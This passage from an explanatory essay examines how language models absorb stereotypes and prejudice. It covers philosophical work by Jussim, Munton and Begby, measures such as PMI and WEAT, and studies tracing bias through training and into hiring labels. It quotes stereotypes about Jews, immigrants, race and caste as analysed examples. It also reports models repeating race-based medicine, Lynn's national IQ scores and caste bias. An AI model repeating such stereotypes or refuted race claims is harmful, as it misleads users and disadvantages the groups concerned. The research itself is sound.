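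In a different reply, the philosopher Sally Haslanger accepts that women under male domination may be more submissive than men, but argues that saying "women are submissive" falsely suggests that they are so by nature. Jussim grants that his evidence doesn't show that people explain group differences correctly. Beeghly thinks Haslanger's point applies only to some cases, because many people attribute differences between the sexes to upbringing. She leaves it open whether most stereotypes are accurate.

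In *Beyond accuracy* (2019), Jessie Munton identifies a flaw that a belief can have even when the statistic behind it is accurate. She distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its *projectability*, the range of new cases to which one may legitimately extend it. In 1950, almost no American judges were women. Anyone who inferred from this accurate statistic that a girl born that year would make a poor judge misunderstood why the number was low.

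Jussim's evidence seems to refute the view that stereotypes are false by definition, but it gives much less reason to trust the stereotypes that machines learn. His studies count each participant's beliefs once, while a web corpus gives the most weight to the people who write most about a group. Even if the average person's picture of immigrants were accurate, the picture in the corpus might not be.

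### Three associations

The distinctions are easier to judge on pairs of words that researchers often find linked in language models.

The association between "nurse" and "woman" is a stereotype. It is accurate as a guess about nurses, since nearly nine in ten registered nurses in the United States are women, but badly wrong as a guess about women, only a few per cent of whom are nurses. Measures of how close two words are, like those explained in the next section, do not distinguish between the two. The stereotype is not negative in itself, but it does harm when people apply it against the evidence, for example when a patient assumes that a surgeon is a nurse because she is a woman.

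The association between "Jewish" and "finance" is a harder case. Jussim once gave his Jewish parents-in-law an example of a stereotype he considered accurate, that Jews are on average richer than other people, and they called him an anti-Semite. Blum points out that comparing averages gives little support to the stereotype, because one group can be richer on average than another even if most of its members are not rich. Blum also notes that Jews built up commercial trades because law or custom shut them out of many other occupations. This history explains where the association came from, but doesn't make it true of anyone now.

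The association between the two words becomes a prejudice when people go on to claim that Jews are greedy or secretly control the banks. Believers can fit any evidence to this claim about causes, taking a Jewish banker as confirmation and a bank with no Jewish bankers as a sign of how well they hide. The same two words can occur together in a history of medieval trade, a lazy joke and a conspiracy theory, so a simple word count would not distinguish between them.

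American census surveys show that about a quarter of adult immigrants have not finished high school, compared with under a tenth of adults born in the country. By that measure, "immigrants are uneducated" is false of roughly three quarters of them. The shares with a university degree are nearly equal. In Canada, which selects many immigrants for their qualifications, immigrants are more likely than natives to have a degree. Munton's point therefore matters in practice, because a model that learned to associate "immigrant" with "uneducated" from American text and applied this to a job applicant in Toronto would go wrong even if all its sources were accurate.

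### When the evidence supports a prejudice

The definition of prejudice above includes the word "unwarranted". In *The Epistemology of Prejudice* (2013), Endre Begby argues that a person can be prejudiced without having mishandled any evidence.

His example is Solomon, a character whom Nomy Arpaly invented and Miranda Fricker later discussed. Solomon grows up in an isolated farming village and believes that women are less capable of abstract thought than men. Everyone there says so, and he has never met a woman who did any abstract thinking. Arpaly and Fricker don't blame him for the belief at this stage. Then he goes to university, meets many brilliant women and keeps his opinion. They say he is now prejudiced because he is ignoring the evidence.

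Begby answers that Solomon only ever believed that women are less intelligent than men on average, not that every woman is less intelligent than every man. Universities select for intelligence, so he can expect the women he meets there to be intelligent, and meeting them gives him little reason to change his belief.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, shows how little:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the belief is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

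Suppose Solomon is 95% sure, which means odds of 19 to 1. He thinks he would meet clever women at university with probability 0.90 if he is right and 0.95 if he is wrong. The new odds are 19 × 0.90 / 0.95, or 18 to 1, so his confidence falls from 95% to 94.7%. If he met clever women somewhere that doesn't select for intelligence, such as a bus queue, the probabilities might be 0.3 and 0.9. Each meeting would then divide the odds by three, and after three of them he ought to think his belief more likely false than true. (The numbers are invented.)

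Everything depends on the initial 19 to 1, which Solomon got largely from what people told him. Begby holds that "testimony is evidence even when it is false or misleading". A child who cannot check a claim or discredit the person making it is rationally required to adjust their beliefs to it.

Begby later extended the argument in a book, *Prejudice* (2021). In a review, McKenna describes one of the book's additions, which Begby calls *evidential preemption*. A speaker makes a claim and adds that other people will deny it and should not be trusted. A listener who is justified in believing the claim is presumably also justified in believing the warning, which protects the claim against later correction.

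McKenna objects that there is something wrong with a belief if its holder is in a position where most of his beliefs on the subject are false, even if they fit his evidence. He also notes that Begby shows when a prejudice would be justified, but not how often people are in that situation. Madva takes this criticism further, arguing that Begby's characters are mostly invented young men cut off from nearly all contrary evidence, and that it is unsurprising that someone in that position can reason well and still be wrong. Napolitano thinks that even Solomon may have less excuse than Begby allows. If Solomon's belief is about the nature of women, he should revise it when he learns that the women in his village never went to school, regardless of how many clever women he has met.

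The disagreement is partly about words because, as Vinten (2025) points out, Begby's central claims concern how to define "prejudice". One can accept his description of Solomon and still use the word "unwarranted", as long as it means unwarranted by the evidence a society has, rather than by the part of that evidence that reached Solomon's village.

### A learner that has only testimony

A language model in pretraining is in a more extreme version of Solomon's position. It receives only text, and nearly all the text about social groups consists of people's claims about them. It can't check those claims by observing people at the university or in the bus queue. If Begby is right that a boy with no means of checking should believe his village, it may seem that a model should believe its corpus.

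The comparison is imperfect because a web corpus, unlike an isolated village, contains statistics, histories of exclusion, memoirs by the people concerned, and refutations along with the slurs. Solomon's excuse was that he had heard only one side, but a large model has been trained on both, even if in poor proportions.

The other difference is that pretraining does not weigh testimony. Begby's child adjusts his opinion of women according to how far he trusts the speaker, whereas pretraining only improves the prediction of text, for which a liar's habits are as useful as an expert's. The result resembles an archive of testimony more than a listener who has made up his mind. The archive includes the preemptive warnings too, so a model can continue a conspiracy theorist's text with reasons not to trust historians. Post-training comes closer to making up a mind, because it rewards some of these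 voices and suppresses others. An unlucky upbringing is therefore a poor excuse for a finished chatbot, since its developers could consult the whole archive and chose what to reward.

Begby writes in Cardiff University's *Prejudiced Belief* (2021) that a person who suffers discrimination has a claim to redress, whether or not the person who discriminated could have known better. If that holds in Solomon's case, it should also hold when no one intended or even noticed the harm, as often happens with a machine.

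### Obscurantist stereotypes

An *obscurantist stereotype* is one upheld by a body of belief that shields it from evidence. The term is stipulated here and is not established in philosophy or computer science. "Nurses are women" has no such body of belief behind it, and anyone who meets three male nurses can relax it. A believer in race science, however, can dismiss a brilliant Black physicist as an exception, and the geneticists who reject the theory as cowards who fear for their careers. Some traditional defences of caste hold that people are born into a low caste because of what they did in an earlier life, a claim that nothing they do in this life could refute.

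Researchers and journalists have found several such beliefs in the output of AI systems. The medical case is the most thoroughly tested. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions, five times each, and had doctors review the answers. All four models at least sometimes repeated race-based claims that medicine has abandoned. One was that Black people have more muscle, so doctors must adjust the kidney function they estimate from a blood test. A widely used formula had multiplied the estimate for Black patients by about 1.16, which made their kidneys look healthier and could delay a transplant. American kidney specialists dropped the adjustment in 2021. Newer models have replaced the four tested, so the study doesn't show how often chatbots make the mistake now. It does show how a refuted belief can persist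 in a corpus that contains decades of textbooks repeating it and only a few years of corrections.

In October 2024, WIRED reported that AI search answers from Google, Microsoft and the search company Perplexity presented national IQ scores from the work of Richard Lynn, a British psychologist who promoted theories of racial difference. Google's system gave Sierra Leone an average of 45.07. IQ tests are scaled to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so this would put the average adult there more than three and a half standard deviations below the mean, in a range that doctors associate with intellectual disability, and no country could function like that. Lynn's figure for Angola rested on 19 people. The two decimal places made the Sierra Leone score look more reliable than samples like these could justify. Because these systems answer from retrieved pages, the incident shows that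 they could repeat race science found online, but it gives little evidence of what their models had absorbed in training.

In 2025, MIT Technology Review tested OpenAI's GPT-5 for caste bias with 105 sentences from an academic data set, each with a blank to fill with "Dalit" or "Brahmin". Dalits are the people whom the caste system treated as untouchable, and Brahmins are the priestly caste at its top. GPT-5 chose the stereotype in 80 of the 105 sentences, filling in "Brahmin" for the learned man and "Dalit" for the sewage cleaner. An unbiased model would choose the stereotype about half the time. The test forced a choice that users would seldom ask for, so the result shows a strong association but not how GPT-5 treats Dalits in conversation.

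None of these tests looked for the protective theory itself. SHADES, a data set that Mitchell and colleagues published in 2025, came closer. It contains more than 300 stereotypes from around the world in 16 languages, all written down and checked by native speakers. When given a stereotype as a prompt, some models defended it with pseudo-scientific claims and invented historical evidence. This is worse than repeating the stereotype, because it gives a reader who doubted the bare claim a reason to believe it.

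A historical objection to the word "obscurantist" is that it suggests priests and superstition, whereas much of race theory came from Enlightenment scientists and other leading scholars. Linnaeus, who founded the modern classification of species, assigned a temperament to each of his human varieties. Kant wrote essays on race. In the nineteenth century the American physician Samuel Morton measured hundreds of skulls.

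The objection is right about the source of these beliefs, so "obscurantist" can only describe how people maintain a belief now, whatever its origin. A bad hypothesis about skulls became obscurantist as its defenders began to protect it from contrary results, and that change has no exact date. Because of this history, such beliefs occur in old encyclopedias, medical textbooks and journal articles with tables, as well as in forum posts by ignorant people. Quality filters tend to keep the encyclopedias, textbooks and articles, and a search limited to forums would miss the beliefs they contain.

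### Whether a machine can be prejudiced

Many people would say it is a mistake to call a machine prejudiced, because prejudice is an attitude and programs have no attitudes. They are right on one common definition. Madva describes prejudice as an objectionable and "affect-laden" social attitude, and Oklahoma State University's psychology textbook *Social Categorization, Stereotyping, and Discrimination* lists dislike, anger, fear, disgust and hatred among its forms. There is no good evidence that a language model feels any of these about Algerians.

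But prejudice doesn't always involve such a feeling, or even a belief. Blum mentions white Americans who grip their bags more tightly when a Black man passes, and who may not notice they are doing it. He explains this by an image of Black people as dangerous, which they may never have put into words or accepted. Munton goes further in *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience*. She argues that some important forms of prejudice consist entirely in which information comes to mind most easily. On this view, a person is prejudiced against a group when the group category has an undue influence on what comes to mind, even if they have no explicit thought or feeling about the group. An interview write-up, Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, notes that the idea may apply to search engines, which rank information.

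It fits the search results of August 2026 well. The police number Google showed for the query about an Algerian was presumably correct, and the advice to stay safe was harmless. The fault was in what the system showed for one nationality and left out for another.

Resistance to evidence, the other half of the definition, also has a counterpart in chatbots. A user who objects to a chatbot's remark about a group will often get an apology and a correction, but the next user gets the original remark, because a conversation does not normally change the model's parameters. This is much like Blum's stereotyper, who accepts the evidence during the encounter and carries on as before afterwards. The person does this to defend a view, whereas the model is not being trained during the conversation, and its developers can retrain it later.

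It seems best to keep the word "prejudiced" in the full sense the objectors intend, and to say that a model can absorb a prejudice without being prejudiced as a person is. A racist pamphlet also contains prejudice but can't hate anyone. Unlike a pamphlet, though, a model can apply the prejudice it contains to a stranger who has just typed in a name.

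## How word statistics become associations in a model

A language model learns to link nurses with women the same way it learns to link coffee with heat. Both links help it predict the next word. In simple models, researchers can trace each step from the words in a corpus to an association, and they have also followed the process through the training of larger models.

### Why the best prediction copies the corpus

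In the earlier example of the plumber, the loss was lowest when the model's probabilities for "his" and "her" equalled their shares in the text. The same is true of any context. Let q(w) be the share of cases in which word w comes next in the corpus, and p(w) the probability that the model gives it. The average loss then splits into two parts:

−Σ q(w) log p(w) = −Σ q(w) log q(w) + Σ q(w) log [q(w) / p(w)]

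The first part depends only on the text, so training cannot change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals q for every word and positive otherwise. A model therefore predicts a corpus best when it reproduces the corpus's frequencies, whatever caused them.

Almost every stretch of text longer than a few words occurs only once, so the model has no frequencies to copy and must carry patterns over from similar contexts. After "the night nurse went to fetch" it may predict "her", even though that phrase never appeared in its training data, because many other sentences about nurses, wards and shifts continued that way. A language model would be useless without this ability to generalise, but it also means that the way nurses are usually described in the corpus will shape the model's predictions about a nurse who never appeared in it.

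### Pointwise mutual information

Researchers need a number for how strongly a text links two words. Counting how often they occur together is not enough, because common words occur near everything. *Pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, compares the actual count with the count to expect if the words had nothing to do with each other:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ]

P(x) is the share of text windows (short stretches of, say, ten words) that contain the word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y.

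An invented corpus has 1,000,000 windows. "She" occurs in 100,000 of them, "he" in 200,000 and "nurse" in 1,000. If "she" and "nurse" were unrelated, about 100 windows would contain both. The actual number is 300, three times as many, so the PMI is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. "He" and "nurse" would be expected to occur together in 200 windows but do so in only 100, half as many, so their PMI is −1 bit.

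Each bit is a factor of two, so the gap of 2.58 bits between the pronouns means that a window with "she" in it is six times as likely to contain "nurse" as a window with "he" (0.3% against 0.05%). The raw counts of 300 and 100 differ by a factor of only three because "he" is twice as common in this corpus.

A short rearrangement connects PMI to prediction:

log₂ P(she | nurse) = log₂ P(she) + PMI(she, nurse)

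A program given only that "nurse" is in the window should assign "she" a probability of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and "he" a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. To predict well, it needs both the general frequency of each pronoun (0.1 and 0.2) and the pronoun's association with "nurse" (3 and 0.5). These can produce different kinds of social bias. For a word not associated with either pronoun, the program would still give "he" twice the probability of "she", because the corpus contains more text about men.

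PMI is known to exaggerate the associations of rare words. A word that occurs in only two windows, one of which contains "she", gets a PMI of 2.32 bits, more than "nurse", which shares 300 windows with "she". Nearness is also a crude guide to meaning. *Sexist textbooks*, an automated analysis of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, gives the example "he went to the doctor", which a simple count records as a link between men and doctors, though the sentence doesn't give the doctor's sex.

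### From counts to word vectors

A *word vector*, or word embedding, is a list of a few hundred numbers that represents a word. Programs such as word2vec learn these lists by predicting which words occur near which. For some time it was unclear what the numbers captured. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that one common version of word2vec in effect compresses a huge table of PMI values. If w is the vector of a word and c the vector of a neighbouring word, training pushes their product towards

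w · c ≈ PMI(w, c) − constant

They also found that a closely related method compresses a table of log conditional probabilities, which are the quantities a language model predicts.

For a vocabulary of 2.2 million words, the full table would have almost five trillion cells, while the vectors have 300 numbers per word. A program can compress the table that much only by giving similar vectors to words with similar rows, meaning words that tend to appear near the same other words.

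Compression has the useful side effect of partly correcting the reporting bias described earlier, and in doing so it recovers stereotypes that writers took for granted. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of "male nurse", which is several times more frequent than "female nurse". A program that only counted such pairs would associate nurses with men and quarterbacks with women. In the word vectors, however, "nurse" is closer to the female words, because "nurse" and "she" share so many other neighbours.

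### A reaction-time test for words

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure associations that people may not admit to. In the test, a person sorts words into categories as fast as possible. Most people are quicker when flowers share a response key with pleasant words than when insects do. Psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how closely a person links flowers with pleasantness.

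Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned this into a test for word vectors, the Word Embedding Association Test or WEAT. It replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and runs from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). The test takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as science words and arts words, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male words and female words. The association of a single word w is

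s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

and the effect size is

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

A positive d means that the X words lean towards A more than the Y words do. The largest possible value is 2. To see how easily chance could produce a result, the test regroups the words at random many times and counts how often the difference is larger.

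Caliskan and her colleagues applied the test to vectors that other researchers had already made with a program called GloVe, using 840 billion tokens from Common Crawl. They took their word lists from published psychological studies, and the vectors reproduced every stereotype the team tested. Flower names were closer than insect names to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. European American first names were closer than African American ones to pleasant words (1.41). Male names were more closely associated with career words and female names with family words (1.81), and science words were closer than arts words to male terms (1.24).

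They also compared the vectors with official statistics. Across 50 occupations, the closeness of an occupation's name to female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of its workers in the United States who were women in 2015. For first names that both sexes use, closeness to female words correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with that name who were women in census data.

The occupation result reflects a fact about the labour market, which the program picked up without being given any employment figures, but the result about African American names corresponds to no fact about the people who have them. Both came from the same calculation on the same text, and nothing in the vectors distinguishes the knowledge from the prejudice. Bryson (2017) stressed in a blog post that the team had not proved prejudice true.

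In an early draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) argued that prejudice differs from other regularities only in its harmful consequences, so no algorithm can find and remove it without knowledge of the society concerned. The published version drops "necessarily" from the title but keeps a related proposal about how people pass prejudice from one generation to the next. It proposes that researchers check whether simply learning the language would be enough before they offer a complicated explanation. This is a suggestion for research, and the vectors are not evidence that children learn prejudice in this way.

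### Analogies, decades and languages

Bolukbasi and colleagues used a different method on word2vec vectors trained on Google News articles, which were written largely by professional journalists. They compared the differences between word vectors, which often capture a relationship. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". It was also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

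The researchers had a program produce 150 word pairs related in roughly the same way as "she" and "he", and asked ten American crowd workers about each pair. At least half of the workers judged 29 pairs to reflect a gender stereotype, such as sewing and carpentry or nurse and surgeon, and 72 to be appropriate, such as queen and king. The ranking of occupations from most female to most male was much the same in the Google News vectors as in vectors from a web crawl (a correlation of 0.81), so it was not peculiar to one corpus.

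Even words with no obvious connection to gender had gender associations. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". This is one reason removing bias from word vectors, which they also attempted, is harder than deleting the links to "he" and "she".

If the vectors reflect the text, they should change when the text does. Nikhil Garg and colleagues tested this in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) by training separate vectors on American writing from successive periods. Some stereotypes weakened over the twentieth century while others grew. For example, the link between Asian surnames and words for outsiders weakened, but in the New York Times the link between Islam and terrorism grew stronger after the attacks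 of 1993 and 2001. The changes followed historical events so closely that the method itself probably didn't create the associations.

Other researchers have compared languages instead of decades. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) translated the association tests to do this. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* applied three gender tests to 82 language editions of Wikipedia and to web text in 75 languages. Its finding is surprising if one expects richer countries to be more equal. The result may reflect those societies, but a translated word list does not always test the same idea, and many languages are spoken in more than one country.

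### What the association tests leave out

Caliskan and colleagues warn against concluding from a WEAT effect size of 1.41 that a program is "more racist" than people, whose average in the original study of first names was 1.17. The spread in the effect size formula comes from differences between people in the human test, but from differences between words in WEAT, which has no test subjects. The web text also has so many kinds of authors that the average represents no particular population.

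The score also measures how cleanly two sets of words separate, not how far apart they are. If two science words have associations of 0.10 and 0.06 towards the male words, and two arts words have −0.04 and −0.08, the effect size is about 1.9. It would still be about 1.9 if all four associations were ten times smaller, although the difference might then be too small to affect anything. A single score also can't show whether the science words lean male and the arts words female, or whether both lean male but one set leans more.

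Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot pointed out a flaw in analogies in *Fair Is Better than Sensational* (2020). The usual program for solving them is not allowed to return any word in the question, so it cannot complete "Man is to doctor as woman is to …" with "doctor", even if that is the closest word. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a generator that looks for pairs of different words, so it can't return the same job for both sexes either.

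It is also uncertain how much detail the vectors capture. Psychologists who study stereotypes often find that people see a group as warm but incompetent, or the reverse. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, a review, describes a study by Kurdi and colleagues of 20 social groups in 600 billion tokens of online text, in which groups more associated with warmth were also more associated with competence. The review takes this as a sign that vectors capture implicit associations, because implicit tests on people showed the same pattern. But words of praise may simply appear in similar contexts, in which case the vectors mainly record whether people write favorably or unfavorably about a group.

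The most practical objection is that a score may not predict what happens when someone uses the vectors. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, 2021) compared WEAT scores with unequal errors in working systems, including hate speech detectors, and found no reliable relationship. Although the association tests are good evidence that a corpus's stereotypes enter the model, they don't reliably indicate how much harm will follow.

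### Tracing an association to single articles

If associations come from text, it should be possible to trace them to particular documents. The direct method would be to remove one document, retrain the vectors and measure how far the score moves. Repeating this for each of more than a million documents would take far too long. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2019) presents a faster method.

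GloVe learns from a table of co-occurrence counts, which is the sum of one table per document. To estimate a document's contribution to the WEAT score, Brunet and colleagues subtract its counts from the total. They then use a statistical technique called influence functions to approximate how the vectors of the test words would change if everything else in the model stayed fixed, and recompute the score from the changed vectors. The difference in scores is the document's estimated contribution.

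They checked the estimates by removing sets of articles and retraining, using a small version of Wikipedia and 20 years of the New York Times. The predicted changes matched the real ones almost perfectly (r² of at least 0.985 in every set-up). Removing the chosen articles nearly always made a significant difference, whereas removing random ones hardly ever did.

In word vectors trained on New York Times articles, the association between science and men had an effect size of 1.14. Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to it, or 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the sign of the effect. Removing 10,000 articles, less than 1% of the corpus, lowered the effect size in separately trained word2vec vectors from 1.35 to 0.11. The vectors remained as good as before at solving ordinary analogies.

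The effect of most of the influential articles is easy to explain. Those that raised the score were mainly about the work of male scientists and engineers, including several obituaries and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. Those that lowered it included a report on the poor pay and recognition of women in astronomy. Hardly any of this writing is prejudiced. The obituaries were presumably accurate, and their subjects were men because science had kept women out when these men were young. This is a clear case of the historical bias described earlier, in which a model learns a misleading association from accurate records. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms, so a search for sentences that link men with science would have missed them.

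Deleting one in 1,400 of the newspaper's articles changed its gender bias score so much partly because of a weakness in the test. Many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their WEAT lists. A rare word's vector depends on few occurrences, so a handful of articles can change it a lot, and WEAT gives it as much weight as a common word. Brunet and colleagues note that this leaves the score open to manipulation. Their method shows convincingly that associations come from identifiable text, but not that a society's idea of science depends on a thousand articles.

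### When stereotypes appear during training

In these older systems, each word has a single vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Modern language models also begin with a vector for each token, but they revise it layer by layer using the context. It was therefore unclear whether simple counts would still explain their associations.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The checkpoints came from models whose developers also publish the training data, mainly OLMo 2 and Pythia. The study measured bias with pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as one saying that Italy is known for being full of lazy people and another that says "diligent" instead of "lazy". A pair counts as biased if the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, adjusted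 for length, and the bias score is the percentage of pairs that count as biased. The pairs came from the collections CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs) and StereoSet (2,106 pairs).

Bias appeared very early in the training of the one-billion-parameter OLMo model. Its CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46% before training to 58% after 130,000 steps, less than 7% of pretraining, and then slowly to just under 60%. About two thirds of the total rise came in the first 10,000 steps, or 0.5% of pretraining. The model also became better at predicting text over the same period. The two measures correlate strongly, but this alone is weak evidence of a link, because any two quantities that rise steeply and then level off will correlate.

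The stronger evidence comes from PMI. In a sample of the model's training text, Yahia and colleagues counted how often the group word in each sentence pair occurred within forty words of the stereotyped trait and of the opposite trait. The difference between the two PMI values shows which trait is more strongly associated with the group word in that text. The researchers then used regressions on ranks to remove the effects of word frequency and sentence length, and tested whether the pairs with the largest differences were also those on which the model leaned most towards the stereotype.

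Before training there was no such relationship. From step 2,000 onwards it was positive and statistically significant in both OLMo and Pythia and on both collections. It strengthened sharply and then stayed fairly stable, and it held for most types of bias separately. Learning from co-occurrence is the simplest explanation, and it is what we would expect from the mathematics of the loss. Something else could in principle produce both the counts and the preferences, but that explanation would also have to account for why the relationship is absent in the untrained model and appears as soon as the model has been trained on some of the text.

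The model scored 46% before training, below the roughly 50% expected from random choice by a model that hasn't learned any stereotypes. Presumably it favours sentences that the software splits into fewer tokens for their length. The distortion is large for some groups. On pairs about religion, the untrained OLMo model chose the stereotype only 21% of the time, and the pretrained one 43%. The pretrained model therefore seems to lean slightly against religious stereotypes when compared with 50%, even though training moved it 22 points towards them. A single score for a finished model can mislead in either direction, so the change during training is the safer measure.

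### Seeds, sources and filters

The counts come from the corpus, so models trained on the same corpus should learn similar associations. Yahia and colleagues tested this with ten small Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training text. The models' final scores were close, ranging from 49% to 53% on CrowS-Pairs and from 57% to 60% on StereoSet.

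Scores for individual types of bias varied more. Those for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 46% to 65%, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the range amounts to 14 pairs. Different seeds came closest to 50% on the two collections, so developers can't reduce bias by training several models and picking the one with the best score.

Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of one billion parameters with the same design but different data recipes. Some recipes left out one source, while others applied a quality filter or mixed two corpora in different proportions. Changing the data changed the scores, but not consistently. Leaving out Reddit brought the scores for gender closer to 50% on both collections, but moved the scores for race in opposite directions on the two. Leaving out FLAN, a set of practice tasks with instructions, slightly lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score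 but raised the score for physical appearance. A filter that kept only the tenth of documents it rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points in one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 in another.

Many of these differences are probably noise. Each score has a margin of error of about two points either way, and in the experiment with seeds, chance alone moved the total by up to four points. The clearest difference came from a recipe in which a classifier kept only the 3% of a web corpus that it rated most educational. The CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59% to 52%, though the StereoSet score fell only from 62% to 60%. One drawback of such filtering is that a filter of the same kind left almost no African American Language in the corpus that Deas and colleagues searched.

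Removing a whole source like Reddit from the training text changes a model's associations little, because the same associations also occur in news, fiction and encyclopedias. Brunet and colleagues could reverse a score by removing 0.07% of the articles only because they chose articles for their effect on a few particular words.

### What post-training leaves in place

Post-training hardly changed the overall CrowS-Pairs score of the one-billion-parameter OLMo model, which went from 59.8% to 59.7%. Some shifts within categories cancelled out. The score for race fell from 60% to 56%, while the scores for gender and nationality rose by three to five points.

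Yahia and colleagues also added random noise to the vectors of the group word, so that the model could no longer process it properly, and the preference for the stereotyped sentence shrank. They then restored the original internal state at one position and layer at a time and measured how much of the lost preference returned. In the three model families with a post-trained version, restoring the group word's state in the first layer brought back roughly 60 to 80% of the lost preference, with similar figures before and after post-training. Transplanting states from the base model into the post-trained one, or the other way round, worked about as well as restoring the model's own states, so post-training seems to have left the stored association largely unchanged.

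Part of the preference for stereotypes that the benchmark measured in this experiment probably has nothing to do with the group. In the OLMo model before post-training, hiding the group word removed only about 40% of the preference for gender stereotypes and about half of it for race and profession. The noise may not have hidden the word completely, but some of the remaining preference probably arises because the stereotyped sentence contains a word to which the model gives a higher probability in any sentence.

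In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett and colleagues had already found that many pairs in both collections expressed no recognisable stereotype or contained two sentences that differed in irrelevant ways. Yahia and colleagues used a revised version of CrowS-Pairs that repairs some of these faults. They also tried a test of multiple-choice questions about people, but it revealed little about how bias develops because the earlier checkpoints mostly chose a particular answer letter whatever the question was.

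The models were also far smaller than the leading chatbots of 2026. None had more than 13 billion parameters, and the experiments on internal states used models with 1 to 1.5 billion. Post-training had barely changed the parameters of those models, so it is not surprising that the associations survived. A company that trained a large model specifically to avoid stereotypes might change more.Sentence preference tests also differ from ordinary chatbot use, because the model chooses between two ready-made sentences instead of writing to a user. The surveys of models' opinions showed that post-training can change what a chatbot writes a good deal.

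Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective measures against bias have to start in pretraining. Their evidence that post-training is not enough is stronger than their evidence that changing pretraining works. Ordinary post-training left the associations in place, but so did nearly all the changes to the pretraining data. None of the 25 recipes brought the StereoSet score below 59%.

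## How human labels, past decisions and ratings carry prejudice

The associations described so far came from text. Models also learn about a society from records of people's decisions and judgments, such as whom a firm hired, what a hospital spent on a patient, or whether a reader found a tweet offensive. Engineers attach such a record to each example as the correct answer and call it a *label*.

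### Choosing what to predict

Before anyone can train a program to find good employees, someone has to define "good" as something a computer can count, such as sales, a manager's ratings or years spent at the firm. This measure is called the *target variable*. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) explains how the choice of target and labels can build in discrimination that nobody intended. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) had already summarised the argument for the American agency that enforces the law on job discrimination. It says that reasonable people will disagree about what makes a good employee, and that each definition can affect protected groups differently. For example, if women leave a firm early because their managers treat them badly, a program that predicts length of stay will rank women lower, even if its predictions are perfect.

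The labels can cause problems even when the target is sensible. An employer may have given disabled workers worse reviews than colleagues who performed no better, and a program trained on those reviews cannot detect this. An employer who has long turned certain people away will also have few examples of them doing well, so the program learns little about what success looks like for them.

### Decisions as labels

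Barocas and Selbst warned that a program might learn to reject women if its examples came from an employer who had consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges. Three years later, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, described a real case much like this. Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to give job applicants between one and five stars. A team in Edinburgh made 500 models for different jobs and places, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, submitted over ten years and mostly by men.

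By 2015 Amazon had noticed that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". The company made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but could not be sure that they wouldn't sort candidates by sex in other ways.

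Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias but also because the models often recommended unqualified people and gave nearly random results. The company told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. By 2018 Amazon was using a much-reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, and a new team was trying again with a focus on diversity.

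Dastin doesn't say what the label was, so his report doesn't establish that the machine copied prejudiced hiring decisions, though people often cite this case as proof that it did. Suppose that 900 men and 100 equally qualified women apply to a firm, which hires a tenth of each. A program trained to predict who gets hired will give no weight to sex, however few women apply. If the firm hires only five of the women, the program will learn to mark women down, because the label records the firm's prejudice. But a program trained instead to pick out résumés that look like those of past engineers may mark down the word "women's" even if the firm hired fairly, because nine in ten of its examples are men. Either could have happened at Amazon. Dastin's five sources, all anonymous, gave no figures for how large the penalties were.

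St George's Hospital Medical School in London used an admissions program in the 1980s. According to the online law journal Jotwell's review of Barocas and Selbst's article, the program reproduced the staff's past decisions with 90 to 95% fidelity, including their racism and sexism.

### Health costs as a label for health needs

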